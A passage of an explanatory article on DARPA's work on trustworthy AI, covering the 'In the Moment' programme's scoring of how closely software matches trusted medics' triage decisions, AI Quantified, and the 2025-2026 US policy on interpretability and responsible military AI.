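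### Choosing as a trusted person would

In the second half of his July 2021 presentation, Turek turned to the problem of evaluating decisions that have no right answer, such as those made under time pressure, with conflicting advice, or when every option will do harm. DARPA's XAI evaluations had mostly avoided this problem, because evaluators can count correct decisions only when there is a right answer.

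Turek borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Several radiologists may outline the same brain tumor differently, so researchers can compare software with the range of expert outlines instead of with a single one. He proposed treating decisions in a similar way:

1. Give a group of trusted people a set of difficult scenarios.
2. Use their responses to calculate numbers that describe how each person makes decisions.
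3. Estimate how these numbers vary across the group.
4. Give the same scenarios to the software and calculate the same numbers for it.
5. Score how closely the software matches the group.

His slides show one decision-maker with an alignment score of 0.83 and another with 0.1, but don't give a formula. One simple measure of alignment is the overlap between two sets of choices. Suppose two soldiers are wounded and a helicopter has room for one. Among trusted medics, 70% would evacuate the soldier with the worse injury and 30% the one more likely to survive. A program that makes these choices 60% and 40% of the time has an overlap of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A program that always evacuates the soldier more likely to survive has an overlap of 0.3.

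DARPA pursued the idea in a program called In the Moment, which it announced in 2022 with Turek as manager. The program used battlefield medical triage as its test case. Kitware and BBN, which had worked on XAI, took part.

In the Moment shifted the test from whether the user understands why a system made a choice to whether the system chooses as someone the user trusts would. This could suit emergencies, when nobody has time to read an explanation. But two decision-makers can agree on every test case for different reasons and disagree on the next one, a weakness Rudin identified in approximations of black boxes. For example, a system might match the medics' choices because it has learned to favor whichever soldier comes first in the description. An evaluator could catch this by reversing the order.

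The value of a high score also depends on choosing the right people to imitate. If the trusted medics share a mistaken belief about an injury, the best-aligned program will repeat their mistake and score well for it. An explanation might reveal the belief.

Patrick Shafto, who had worked on Bayesian teaching at Rutgers as part of XAI, was the first manager of another DARPA program, AI Quantified. The program seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will succeed. Like the competence program, it aims to establish when people can rely on a system, without necessarily explaining the system's individual decisions.

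### The 2025 call for interpretability research

In July 2025, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that engineers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output, and that this makes such models hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. DARPA had described the same basic problem nine years earlier. The White House recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

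The proposal differs from XAI in emphasis because interpretability research mostly serves specialists, whereas DARPA started XAI for end users. The plan did not fund the new program or set a deadline for it, so the recommendation alone is not evidence that DARPA carried it out.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. It described responsible AI in terms of models that give objectively truthful answers and that the military can use for any lawful purpose. A model could meet both conditions without explaining its answers. The 2023 weapons directive, which requires that relevant personnel be able to explain a weapon's technology, was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement to supply AI to the department. The department has moved its 2020 announcement of the five principles to a historical section of its website, but the directive still applies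 those principles to AI in weapons.
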